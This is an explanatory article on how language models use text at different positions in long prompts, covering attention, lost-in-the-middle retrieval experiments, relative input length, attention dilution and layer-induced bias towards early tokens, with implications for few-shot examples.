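# Position sensitivity in long-context language models and its limits on few-shot examples

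## How a language model reads a prompt that contains examples

Position sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to use a piece of text better or worse depending on where it appears in the input. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that takes a stretch of text (the prompt) and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Users can now put several novels into one prompt, but models do not use all of it equally well. On some tasks, accuracy is lowest for information in the middle of the input, a pattern known as the lost-in-the-middle effect. This matters when a prompt teaches a task through worked examples, because a model that makes little use of text far from the question may gain little from a hundredth example. Whether that happens depends partly on how the model computes its answer and partly on what "far" or "earlier" means.

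### A short prompt with three examples

Suppose somebody wants to sort hotel reviews into good and bad ones. A prompt for the job could look like this:

```
The room smelled of damp -> negative
Our host remembered every name -> positive
Breakfast ran out before eight -> negative
The garden was a joy at dusk ->
```

The first three lines are examples, each pairing an input with the output the user wants. Many papers call them demonstrations or shots. The last line is the query, the new input the model must answer, here by supplying the missing label. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, use prompts with this layout but with invented labels, so that "foo" marks the pleasant sentences and "bar" the complaints. No model can have memorised that pairing during training, so a model that labels the query correctly has learned it from the prompt.

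In-context learning is picking up a task from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, contrasts it with fine-tuning, which changes the weights and typically takes thousands of examples or more. The paper calls a prompt with only an instruction zero-shot, one with a single added example one-shot, and one with several few-shot. It leaves open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Gao and Gao's invented labels answer only part of this question, because the model may already know how to tell a compliment from a complaint.

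Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, write the model's prediction for a query *x* as

$$P_M(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n, x)$$

where each pair (*x*₁, *y*₁) and so on is one example. The formula makes plain that examples are simply more text to the left of the query. A model has no separate store for them, so whatever position does to ordinary text it can do to examples too.

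Models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The sample prompt is about thirty tokens long. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens per page.

### Attention, step by step

Most large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately.

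The model has to produce a label at the last arrow of the sample prompt. From each token's vector, it computes three shorter vectors: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (Every token has a query vector, which is different from the query at the end of the prompt.) To score how relevant an earlier token is to the arrow, the model multiplies the arrow's query vector by the earlier token's key vector, number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries in the key vector. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 64 numbers, so they divided by 8. They suspected that without the division, long vectors would produce very large scores and slow down training.

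A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. If *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the score that token *i* computes for token *j*, the weight is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n} e^{s_{in}}}$$

With only three tokens to choose from, and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the calculation is short:

| Token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67 |
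| B | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 11.11 = 0.09 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, and a token that scores one point higher than another always gets about 2.7 times its weight. The weights must also sum to one, even when no earlier token is useful. Attention therefore "has to go somewhere", as Gao and Gao put it, and in the models they studied it goes to the first token of the prompt whenever no earlier token is relevant to a head. A token that absorbs weight in this way, whatever its content, is called an attention sink.

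The model then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. This sum is the attention output for the arrow.

An attention head is one such calculation, with its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each of six layers. The largest GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of 96 layers, so every token has 9,216 sets of weights, and any single figure for "the attention a token receives" is an average over heads that may behave quite differently. Each layer also adds its output to the vector that came in, so by the upper layers the vector at the word "negative" holds much more than the word itself.

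Models that generate text restrict the attention described so far, so that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. They set the score for every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. This causal mask keeps a model from using the word it is supposed to predict. In the sample prompt, the opening word "The" can attend only to itself. The line about the host can draw on the line about the damp room but not on the one about breakfast, and the query can draw on all three. Because of the mask, the model computes exactly the same vectors for the examples whatever query follows them.

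*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) points out that, apart from the mask, attention loses the order of the words, so models need a positional encoding to restore it. Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that depends on the token's position. Rotary position embedding, now the most common method, instead rotates each query and key vector by an angle proportional to its token's position. When the model multiplies a query by a key to get a score, the angles subtract, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains. Every head can use this distance, but how strongly a head favours nearby tokens also depends on its trained matrices.

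### Why an attention weight is not a measure of use

How much a token adds to the sum depends on both its attention weight and the length of the value vector that the weight multiplies, so a weight of 0.67 doesn't mean that the model relies on that token for two thirds of its answer. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. For this reason, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector rather than the weight.

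Direction matters as well, since two vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore define a token's contribution as a product of three factors:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Here *v* is the token's value vector, after a final projection, and *o* is the output of the attention step. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and negative when *v* partly opposes *o*. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the weight alone accounted for about 8% of the variation in contribution for the first token of a text and about 45% for all later tokens. Weight and direction together accounted for 83% for the later tokens. The researchers then deleted the tokens that each measure ranked as important, leaving sinks in place. The model's predictions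 suffered most when tokens were ranked by contribution and least when they were ranked by raw weight. These deletions used texts of at most 512 tokens, so the percentages may not hold for long prompts.

The first token shows the gap most clearly. It receives a lot of attention weight, but its value vector is short and points slightly away from the others. It supplies little content but still affects the answer. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank its value vector towards zero, predictions got worse. They argue that the vector cancels the noise that many small weights would otherwise add up to.

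Information from an example can also reach the query indirectly, through the example's label. In the three models that Gao and Gao examined, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example's sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. Heads in the upper layers then collect this information from the labels. So a low attention weight from the final arrow to "smelled of damp" would not mean that the first example went unused.

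Researchers have argued over whether attention weights show which tokens a model uses since at least 2019, when *Is Attention Interpretable?* reported many cases in which the tokens with the highest weights had little effect on a model's decision. A more recent test changes the weights directly. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, first confirmed in several small models that the average weight on a token drops steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens of distance and then levels off. They then raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they suspected of helping to carry context forward. The weight on those tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a Llama model of about one billion parameters, and gains and losses cancelled out in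 OPT-1.3B. A more targeted change might still help, since they applied the same bonus in every head and layer and checked the shift in weight only at a distance of five tokens. Even so, finding that a token receives less weight does not establish that the model uses it less. To establish that, researchers have to change something and see how the model's answers change.

### Four meanings of "earlier"

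The claim that models neglect earlier text can mean four different things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

| Meaning | In the sample prompt | How an experimenter varies it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the prompt | The opening word "The" | Put a different token first |
| Distance from the query | The number of tokens between an example and the last line | Insert unrelated text in between |
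| Order among the examples | The damp room comes before the host, the host before breakfast | Shuffle the three lines |
| Place of the example block | All three lines stand ahead of the query | Move the block relative to the query or to any instructions |

A token's distance from the query and its position at the start of the prompt can have opposite effects on how much attention it receives. Dangal and Shakya found this by accident when they measured the attention weight on tokens at distances of 5 to 100. The weight fell with distance as expected but rose sharply at 100, because their sampling method made the token at that distance the first token of the text. In Llama-3.2-1B, the weight there was about 3.7 times the weight at a distance of five tokens. They reasonably excluded that distance from their analysis, but the result shows that attention can fade with distance for nearly every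 token and still be high for the most distant one.

Order is harder to separate from distance, because the last example in a list is also the nearest to the query. Gao and Gao found that about two dozen attention heads push the model away from whichever label came last. When they disabled those heads, their models favoured the most recent label. Their prompts had at most twelve short examples, so the bias arises well before length becomes a problem. Testing whether order or nearness causes the bias would require adding filler after the last example, or shuffling the examples while keeping the distances fixed.

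Moving the whole block of examples before or after the query can also affect the output, even if the order among the examples stays the same. Google's *Long context* guide for its Gemini models advises users to put the query after all the other material, especially when the prompt is long. The causal mask gives one reason to expect a difference. If the query comes first, the model can draw on it while processing the examples. If it comes last, the model processes the examples without it but can draw on all of them when it processes the query.

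### Advertised and effective context windows

Early few-shot prompts were short because context windows were small. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, and Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples because that was how many would fit. Zhang and colleagues list an average of about 27 tokens for an example from SST-5, a sentiment dataset, and about 79 for one from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. At those lengths, GPT-3's window would hold roughly 77 SST-5 examples or 25 HellaSwag examples, with no room left for a query.

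Windows have since grown about five hundredfold. Google describes growth from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, then 128,000, and then a million with Gemini, enough for eight novels of average length. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, from September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, as does its *Compare models* page for the company's latest models. These advertised figures usually need qualification. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, because the window must also hold up to 128,000 tokens of output, and Anthropic's paid chat plans offer some models with half the window of others. Still, 922,000 tokens would hold roughly 35,000 examples from SST-5, and windows this large have made many-shot prompting, with hundreds or thousands of examples, possible.

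A model's advertised context window is the amount of text it accepts. Its effective context window is the length up to which added text still helps on a given task, so it varies by task and can't be stated as one number. According to Google's guide, Gemini models find a single fact in a long input about 99% of the time but do less well when a prompt asks for several facts at once, so someone who needs 100 facts at 99% accuracy may have to send 100 separate requests. The database company Chroma tested 18 models in 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and reported in *Context Rot* that their results became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as repeating a list of words. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may hold up better.

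A model can become less reliable as its prompt grows without having reached its effective window. Each added example may make the prompt slightly harder to process and still be worth including if it contains information the others lack. Accuracy can also stop rising at fifty examples in a model that uses every position equally well, because the fifty-first is redundant. An experiment that only adds examples and records the score cannot separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of what the examples contain.

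## Retrieval experiments: moving one fact through a long input

To separate the effects of position and content, an experimenter can put one fact into a long text, ask a question that only this fact answers, and then move the fact while keeping everything else the same. Researchers call this a needle-in-a-haystack test. It measures how reliably a model can use each part of its input, and that reliability limits how much an example placed there can contribute. The test is an imperfect stand-in for a prompt full of worked examples, because a query seldom depends on one example the way the question depends on the fact.

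### Twenty passages, one of them with the answer

The lost-in-the-middle effect got its name from experiments by Liu, Lin and colleagues in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Their main task used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and whose answers annotators had marked in Wikipedia. Each prompt held one passage with the answer and 9, 19 or 29 distractors (passages without it), followed by the question. A search program chose the distractors that best matched the question, so the right passage did not stand out by its topic. No passage was longer than 100 tokens. The researchers moved the answer by reordering the passages and changed the prompt's length by adding or removing distractors. For OpenAI's models, the three prompt lengths averaged about 1,500, 2,900 and 4,400 tokens.

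The experiments also included two reference measurements. A model's accuracy with no passages shows how much it can answer from memory, and its accuracy with only the passage containing the answer shows roughly the best it can do. The table gives both, in percent, beside the results for twenty passages.

| Model | No passages | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
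| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the answer moved through the twenty passages. It was highest when the answer came first, lowest when it came tenth, and somewhat higher again when it came last. With the answer in tenth place, the model scored 53.8%, slightly below the 56.1% it scored from memory with no passages.

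That comparison with memory holds only for OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer more questions from memory than the other three, so its memory score was harder to beat. Claude-1.3 stayed well above its memory score at every position, and its best and worst positions were only about four points apart. LongChat did much better with the answer in the first passage than anywhere else, so its curve is closer to a slope than a U. All four models also lost a good deal of accuracy to the added passages, even at their best position. GPT-3.5-Turbo's best score with nineteen distractors was 12.5 points below its score with the right passage alone.

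Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations for the U-shaped curve. Replacing the distractors with random Wikipedia passages made the task easier and raised accuracy, but the U remained. The models might also have learned from their training data that search results are ranked by relevance, and so given more weight to the first ones. When the researchers shuffled the distractors and said so in the prompt, accuracy fell slightly when the answer was at the start and rose slightly when it was elsewhere, but the curve was still a U. GPT-4, tested on a sample of 500 questions, scored higher than the other models but had the same curve. Among Meta's Llama-2 models, the one with 7 billion parameters favoured only the end of the input, while those with 13 and 70 billion favoured both ends. Liu and colleagues suspect that model size explains why earlier studies, on models with fewer than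 a billion parameters, found recency bias but no primacy bias.

Their other task required neither language understanding nor memorized facts. The prompt contained 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the identifier paired with a given one, which a few lines of code can do perfectly. Claude-1.3 made almost no mistakes at any length. With 300 pairs (about 15,000 tokens), the accuracy of the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position.

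In this second task, the same model answered every question correctly when the researchers put the requested identifier before the pairs as well as after them. The causal mask could explain the gain, since it keeps a model from using a request at the end while it processes the pairs. On the Wikipedia task, though, repeating the question before the passages hardly changed the results. Accuracy rose slightly when the answer came first and fell slightly elsewhere, so putting the question only at the end cannot be the main cause of the U-shaped accuracy curve on that task.

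Liu and colleagues' last experiment bears more directly on how much to put in a prompt. They gave the models increasing numbers of top search results, with no guarantee that any contained the answer. The search program kept finding more passages containing the answer well beyond the twentieth result, but the models' accuracy barely rose. Going from 20 passages to 50 added about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3. For these models, the effective context window on this task was about 3,000 tokens, a small part of what the larger versions accepted.

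### Length as a share of the window

Later studies disagreed about whether the U exists. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that the studies that had found it used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while a benchmark with inputs of about 100,000 tokens had not found it. They suggested that researchers had been measuring length the wrong way, and defined the relative input length as

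$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{L_{\text{input}}}{L_{\text{max}}}$$

where the denominator is the size of the model's context window. A prompt of 4,000 tokens has a relative input length of 0.5 in a model with an 8,000-token window and about 0.03 in one with a 128,000-token window.

The experiments used six open models with three context window sizes. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2-27B accept about 8,000 tokens, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen-2.5-32B about 32,000, and Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B about 128,000. The four datasets have 100 items each. One compares people by attributes such as age and speed, another places people in rooms, the third requires applying a rule to two facts, and the fourth tracks objects as somebody moves them between boxes. Each item has a retrieval question, which the text answers outright, and a reasoning question, which the model has to answer by inference. For example, if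 the text states that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, the retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian.

Veseli and colleagues put the relevant text at the start, in the middle or at the end of the input and filled the rest with irrelevant text, at seven lengths from 6% to 100% of the window. They wrote the accuracies for the three positions as acc<sup>F</sup> (first), acc<sup>M</sup> (middle) and acc<sup>L</sup> (last), and defined the intensity of each bias as a difference from the middle:

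$$\text{PriMi} = acc^F - acc^M \qquad \text{ReCi} = acc^L - acc^M$$

PriMi measures primacy bias and ReCi recency bias. A third measure, LiMi, stands for the lost-in-the-middle effect:

$$\text{LiMi} = \begin{cases} \text{PriMi} + \text{ReCi} & \text{when both are positive} \\ 0 & \text{in all other cases} \end{cases}$$

Two sets of invented accuracies show how the measures behave:

| Input length | First | Middle | Last | PriMi | ReCi | LiMi |
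|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the window | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| The full window | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the second row, LiMi is zero because the model has become much worse at using the start of its input, so the middle is no longer the worst place. The model is no better at using its input overall. Its accuracy now falls steadily with distance from the end, a pattern called distance-based bias. LiMi can also jump abruptly. If the first accuracy in the second row were 0.76, LiMi would be 0.21, but at 0.74 it would be 0. Because a very small change in accuracy can cause a sharp fall in LiMi, the separate curves for primacy and recency are a safer guide.

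Those curves followed a similar pattern across the six models. Primacy bias held roughly steady until the input filled about half of the window, then dropped steeply. On the retrieval questions it fell below zero, meaning the start had become a worse position than the middle. Recency bias grew up to the halfway point and then levelled off. LiMi peaked when the input filled about a quarter of the window for reasoning and a bit over a third for retrieval, and it shrank quickly beyond half. At full length, performance could be best at the end, worse in the middle and worst at the start. Llama-3-70B showed this order on the reasoning questions, and the rise from start to end was also marked in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B.

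This could settle the earlier disagreement. Short inputs that take up a small part of the window would produce a U-shaped accuracy curve, and very long ones would not, because the advantage for facts near the start collapses. The best evidence for measuring length as a share of the window is that the bias changed at a similar share in all the models, even though half the window is about 4,000 tokens for two of them and 64,000 for two others.

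Some of the 2023 results do not fit this account well. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, with windows of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Prompts with twenty passages filled almost three quarters of the smaller window and less than a fifth of the larger one, yet both versions had the full U and never differed by more than 0.3 points at any position. OpenAI may have served much the same model under two limits, in which case little can be inferred from the advertised window about how the model works. That would not explain the results for Llama-2, which has a window of 4,096 tokens. The same twenty passages take up about 3,500 tokens in LongChat, a model built on an earlier Llama. The two larger Llama-2 models had a U with their windows more than four fifths full. The halfway mark therefore seems to hold for the six models that Veseli and colleagues tested, but it may not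 hold for others.

*HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long-context models, supports the weaker claim that the start of the input loses its advantage when inputs get long. It placed facts at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and its tests included three sets of factual questions and a lookup task like the one with random identifiers. The models generally did best when the fact was near the end of the input, and on long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. However, Llama-3 and Llama-3.2 still tended to favour the beginning.

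Veseli and colleagues also used their paired questions to test whether position affects finding a fact or reasoning with it. Llama-3.1-70B answered 76% of the reasoning questions correctly when it had answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 42% when it had not. For Qwen-2.5-32B the figures were 82% and 38%. When retrieval succeeded, reasoning accuracy varied much less with position, and hardly at all for Mistral-Small-24B. This suggests that most of the loss happens when the model has to find the fact. The evidence is a correlation, however. All the questions also have yes-or-no answers, so guessing alone would get half of the retrieval questions right, and some retrieval failures would be counted as successes.

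The study has other limits. Testing three positions can show that the middle is worse than the ends, but not where the decline begins or whether accuracy varies within the first tenth of the input. The models are open ones that newer releases have since overtaken, and none has a window above 128,000 tokens. Tests that fill a long window are also expensive. The researchers estimated that running their full set of experiments on GPT-4 Turbo would cost about $10,000. To check whether their findings extend beyond invented stories, they took 100 obscure factual questions that three of the models could not answer from memory and supplied the right Wikipedia page among irrelevant ones at five lengths. The same shift appeared.

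### The size of the fact and the text around it

In the experiments so far, the passage that held the answer had a roughly fixed size. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, varied both its size and its position. For each biomedical question, general-knowledge question and mathematics problem, they prepared a small, a medium and a large passage, with each larger passage containing the smaller one. For a general-knowledge question, the small passage was the sentence with the answer, the medium one was the paragraph around it, and the large one added four paragraphs on either side. They surrounded the passage with about 20,000 tokens of related text that did not contain the answer. All seven models did well when they saw only the passage, whatever its size, so none of the questions was too hard on its own.

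Adding the other text lowered accuracy most when the passage was small. On the biomedical questions, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash averaged 48% over all positions with small passages, 62% with medium ones and 73% with large ones, compared with 96% for a passage on its own. Position accounted for much of the gap. The model scored 94% with a small passage at the start of the input and 33% with the same passage near the end. With a large passage, its score fell only from 84% to 65%. The differences were smallest on general-knowledge questions, perhaps because the models could answer many of them from memory.

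In Bianchi and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell as the fact moved later in the input, the opposite of distance-based bias. The choice of models can't fully explain the difference from Veseli and colleagues' results, because both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B. Bianchi and colleagues' inputs filled about 16% of that model's window, a length at which Veseli and colleagues had found a U-shaped accuracy curve with high accuracy for facts near the end.

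Differences in the material may matter more. Bianchi and colleagues chose distractors that resembled the question, while Veseli and colleagues padded their inputs with unrelated text. In three of their four datasets, Veseli and colleagues also put each fact in a short narrative that repeated it. In one narrative, the fact that a ballroom has blue walls appears five times, which makes it far harder to miss than a single sentence. Bianchi and colleagues also note a confound in their own design. They kept the amount of surrounding text fixed, so a larger passage took up a larger share of the input, and its size and its share may each explain part of the result.

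The small passages are probably the closer comparison for few-shot prompting, since many examples are only a few dozen tokens long. The comparison is rough because a prompt normally contains many examples of the same task, and a model that misses one may still learn from the others.

Chroma also looked at position in the 2025 tests that found 18 models less reliable on longer inputs. The company sells software that searches a collection of documents and passes only the relevant parts to a model, so it gains if customers believe that long prompts are unreliable. It has, however, published the code for repeating its tests. In its needle tests, Chroma hid a sentence at 11 positions and 8 input lengths, up to each model's maximum window, and found no notable variation with position.

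The researchers found much larger effects from other features of the text than from the needle's position. Accuracy dropped faster with length when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. For example, if the question asked about a classmate's writing advice, a distractor might describe a professor's. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences than when the essays kept their logical order. In another test, on long chat histories, the models did much better with about 300 relevant tokens than with the full 113,000.

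Position did matter in one of Chroma's tests. The models had to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence, and they placed the different word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. But to put that word in place 5,000, a model must first write 4,999 copies of the other word without losing count, and each copy adds to the model's input. The result therefore does not show that the models had better access to the start of the prompt.

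Two later studies of systems that answer from retrieved documents did find position effects, but differ on which end is better. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used questions that need facts from two to four passages. Accuracy was highest with the relevant passages at the end and lowest with them in the middle. *BERAG* (2026) tested two generations of Alibaba's Qwen-VL models, which take images as well as text, on 256 questions with twenty documents each. Qwen2-VL did poorly when the right document was between fifth and twelfth place. Qwen3-VL did better overall but still strongly favoured documents in the first four places. These tests motivate a method that ignores document order, so the researchers had a reason to look for a position effect, but moving one document through the list is a fair test of it.

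### Retests in 2026

Most of the models described so far are old by the standards of late 2026. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still hold. They ran the original set-up of each one on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. They list the failure to find facts in the middle of a long input among the findings that have expired.

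Queen and Zou count a finding as expired if a fifth or less of its original effect remains. To estimate this, they divide the size of the effect in each newer model by its size in the original paper, fit a trend line to these ratios over the models' release dates, and take the line's value for September 2026. For example, if a paper reported that accuracy was 20 points lower in the middle of the input than at the ends, the finding would count as expired once the trend line fell to 0.2, a gap of 4 points. By this measure, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

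The verdict describes a trend across models, and Queen and Zou point out that an expired effect can remain strong in some of them, so the verdict doesn't conflict with the result for Qwen3-VL. It is also limited to the lengths of the original set-ups, because rerunning a set-up means keeping its length. The longest prompts in Liu and colleagues' experiments were about 15,000 tokens, or 1.5% of a million-token window. Good results there show that newer models have largely overcome the failure at the lengths where researchers first saw it. They don't show how well those models find a fact in the middle of 500,000 tokens, or one that the question describes in different words.

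Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, studied position sensitivity in systems that pass search results to a model. They first drew repeated samples of test questions from the same pool, varying the sample size, and found that small samples could hide or exaggerate an effect of document order. For example, if a model answers 75% of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of that score is about 4 points, so a 5-point difference between two positions may be due to chance. The researchers worked out how many questions give a stable result at a reasonable cost, then used fixed sets of that size to retest the lost-in-the-middle effect in current models.

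They then dropped an assumption shared by most of the experiments above, that the right document is always in the prompt. A real search program sometimes misses it or ranks it below documents that only look relevant. Under these conditions, the effects of document order and prompt length depended strongly on the model and the quality of the search results, and conclusions from the experiments that made this assumption did not always hold. Reordering documents to suit a published curve of accuracy by position may therefore not help, or may reduce accuracy, with a different model or a weaker search program.

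Gabín and colleagues also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies in its results to too few questions and the use of language models to grade the answers. Chroma's needle tests share both features. They used one question and eight versions of the needle for each of two text collections, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Chroma's failure to find a position effect is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of models and prompts.

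## Theory: why attention to early text can weaken as a prompt grows

The retrieval experiments gave conflicting results about whether models use the start, the middle or the end of a long input least. Theorists have tried to derive such patterns from the transformer's design by working out how attention weights change as the prompt grows and as layers are added.

### Dilution: less weight for each token

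Softmax weights sum to one, so every token added to a prompt takes some weight away from the others. Suppose that one earlier token holds the information the model needs, and that its score is *g* points higher than the scores of *T* other tokens, which are all tied. Only the differences between scores matter, so the tied scores can be set to 0. Each tied token then adds 1 to the softmax sum, and the relevant token adds *e* to the power *g*, which gives it a weight of

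$$\alpha = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + T}$$

With a lead of 8 points, the numerator is about 2,981. The table shows how the weight shrinks as *T* grows, and how large a lead the token would need to keep three quarters of the weight.

| Other tokens (*T*) | Weight with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

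This loss of weight through length alone is attention dilution. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a more general version. If at least *m* competing tokens score no more than Δ points below the relevant one, its weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}$$

The lemma also shows that in a prompt of *T* tokens, a token whose score exceeds every other token's by at least log((*T* − 1)(1 − ε)/ε) has an attention weight of at least 1 − ε. This lead grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase, so a model whose heads could produce leads of 15 points would have little dilution even at a million tokens. The lemma does not show whether training produces such leads.

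Tied competitors are also the worst case. If 1,000 of a prompt's 100,000 competing tokens score 8 points below the relevant token and the rest score 16 points below, the relevant token keeps a weight of 0.74, almost as much as in a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The weight depends mainly on the number of close competitors, which may be why the models Liu and colleagues tested did better among random Wikipedia passages than among passages that resembled the question.

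Bansal and colleagues planted a one-line bug in a code repository and gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models between 5 and 10,000 lines of the code around it. In a second task, they planted one faulty entry in a bank log of 25 to 500 transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding text grew, even though the error stayed the same. Dilution would produce this result, but so would the simpler fact that longer code contains many more lines that could pass for a bug, and we can't separate the two causes from accuracy alone.

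Letting the models write out their reasoning before answering helped with short inputs but did little for long ones. For a single attention layer, Bansal and colleagues prove that a generated token can pick up the relevant token's content only in proportion to its own attention weight on that token. If every generated token's weight is tiny, generating more tokens doesn't help. But if one generated token does place substantial weight on the relevant token, it can carry that information to the end of the prompt, where later tokens can use it.

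Dilution affects a prompt full of examples differently from a search for one fact. Suppose that one token in fifty is an example's label, and that an attention head scores every label 8 points above everything else. The labels together get about 98% of the attention weight whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 100,000, because the number of labels grows in proportion to the prompt's length, though each of the 2,000 labels in the longer prompt gets only about 0.05%. Dilution does harm the prompt when only a few examples are relevant to the query and the head scores the others almost as high.

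Dilution does not depend on where the relevant token is, because shuffling the prompt while keeping every score the same would leave every weight the same. Dilution by itself therefore doesn't explain why early text would lose more attention than late text. A difference between positions has to come from the scores or from what happens over several layers.

### How stacked layers favour the start

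Because of the causal mask, information from early tokens can reach the end of the prompt by more routes than information from late ones. If each line of the sample prompt about hotel reviews is a single token and all attention scores are equal, the query line takes a quarter of its information from each of the four lines, including itself, in the first layer. The line about the host becomes an even mix of itself and the line about the damp room, and the line about breakfast becomes an even mix of the first three lines. In the second layer, the query line again takes a quarter from each line, but the lines after the first are now mixtures. All four contain information about the damp room, so its share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.52. Only two contain information about breakfast, so its share is (1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.15.

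| Layers | Damp room | Host | Breakfast | Query line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that this drift occurs even when attention scores are unequal. They study networks made only of attention layers and multiply the layers' attention matrices together to get each input token's cumulative share in the final vectors. They assume that the query and key matrices at every layer, and the accumulated value matrices, stay below a fixed size. Under these conditions, every attention weight that the mask permits stays above some positive number, however irrelevant the token. Because the first token can attend only to itself, it keeps the share it has, and each layer adds a little more. As the number of layers grows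 without limit, the first token's share approaches one.

The theorem describes a limit that real models may be far from. In a 100,000-token prompt, the last token's attention weights cover 100,000 tokens and sum to one, so ε can be at most 1/100,000. At that value, the bound for the second token is still about 0.999 after 100 layers, which rules out almost nothing. Only the direction of the drift, towards earlier text, carries over to a network of ordinary depth.

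### Penalties for distance

Attention to early text weakens when scores fall with distance. Some models use a positional encoding called ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed amount *m* from a token's score for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues call this a decay mask. If *m* is 0.01 and the relevant token has the same 8-point lead as before, its weight in a single layer is about 0.92 at a distance of 100 tokens, 0.35 at 400 and 0.01 at 800.

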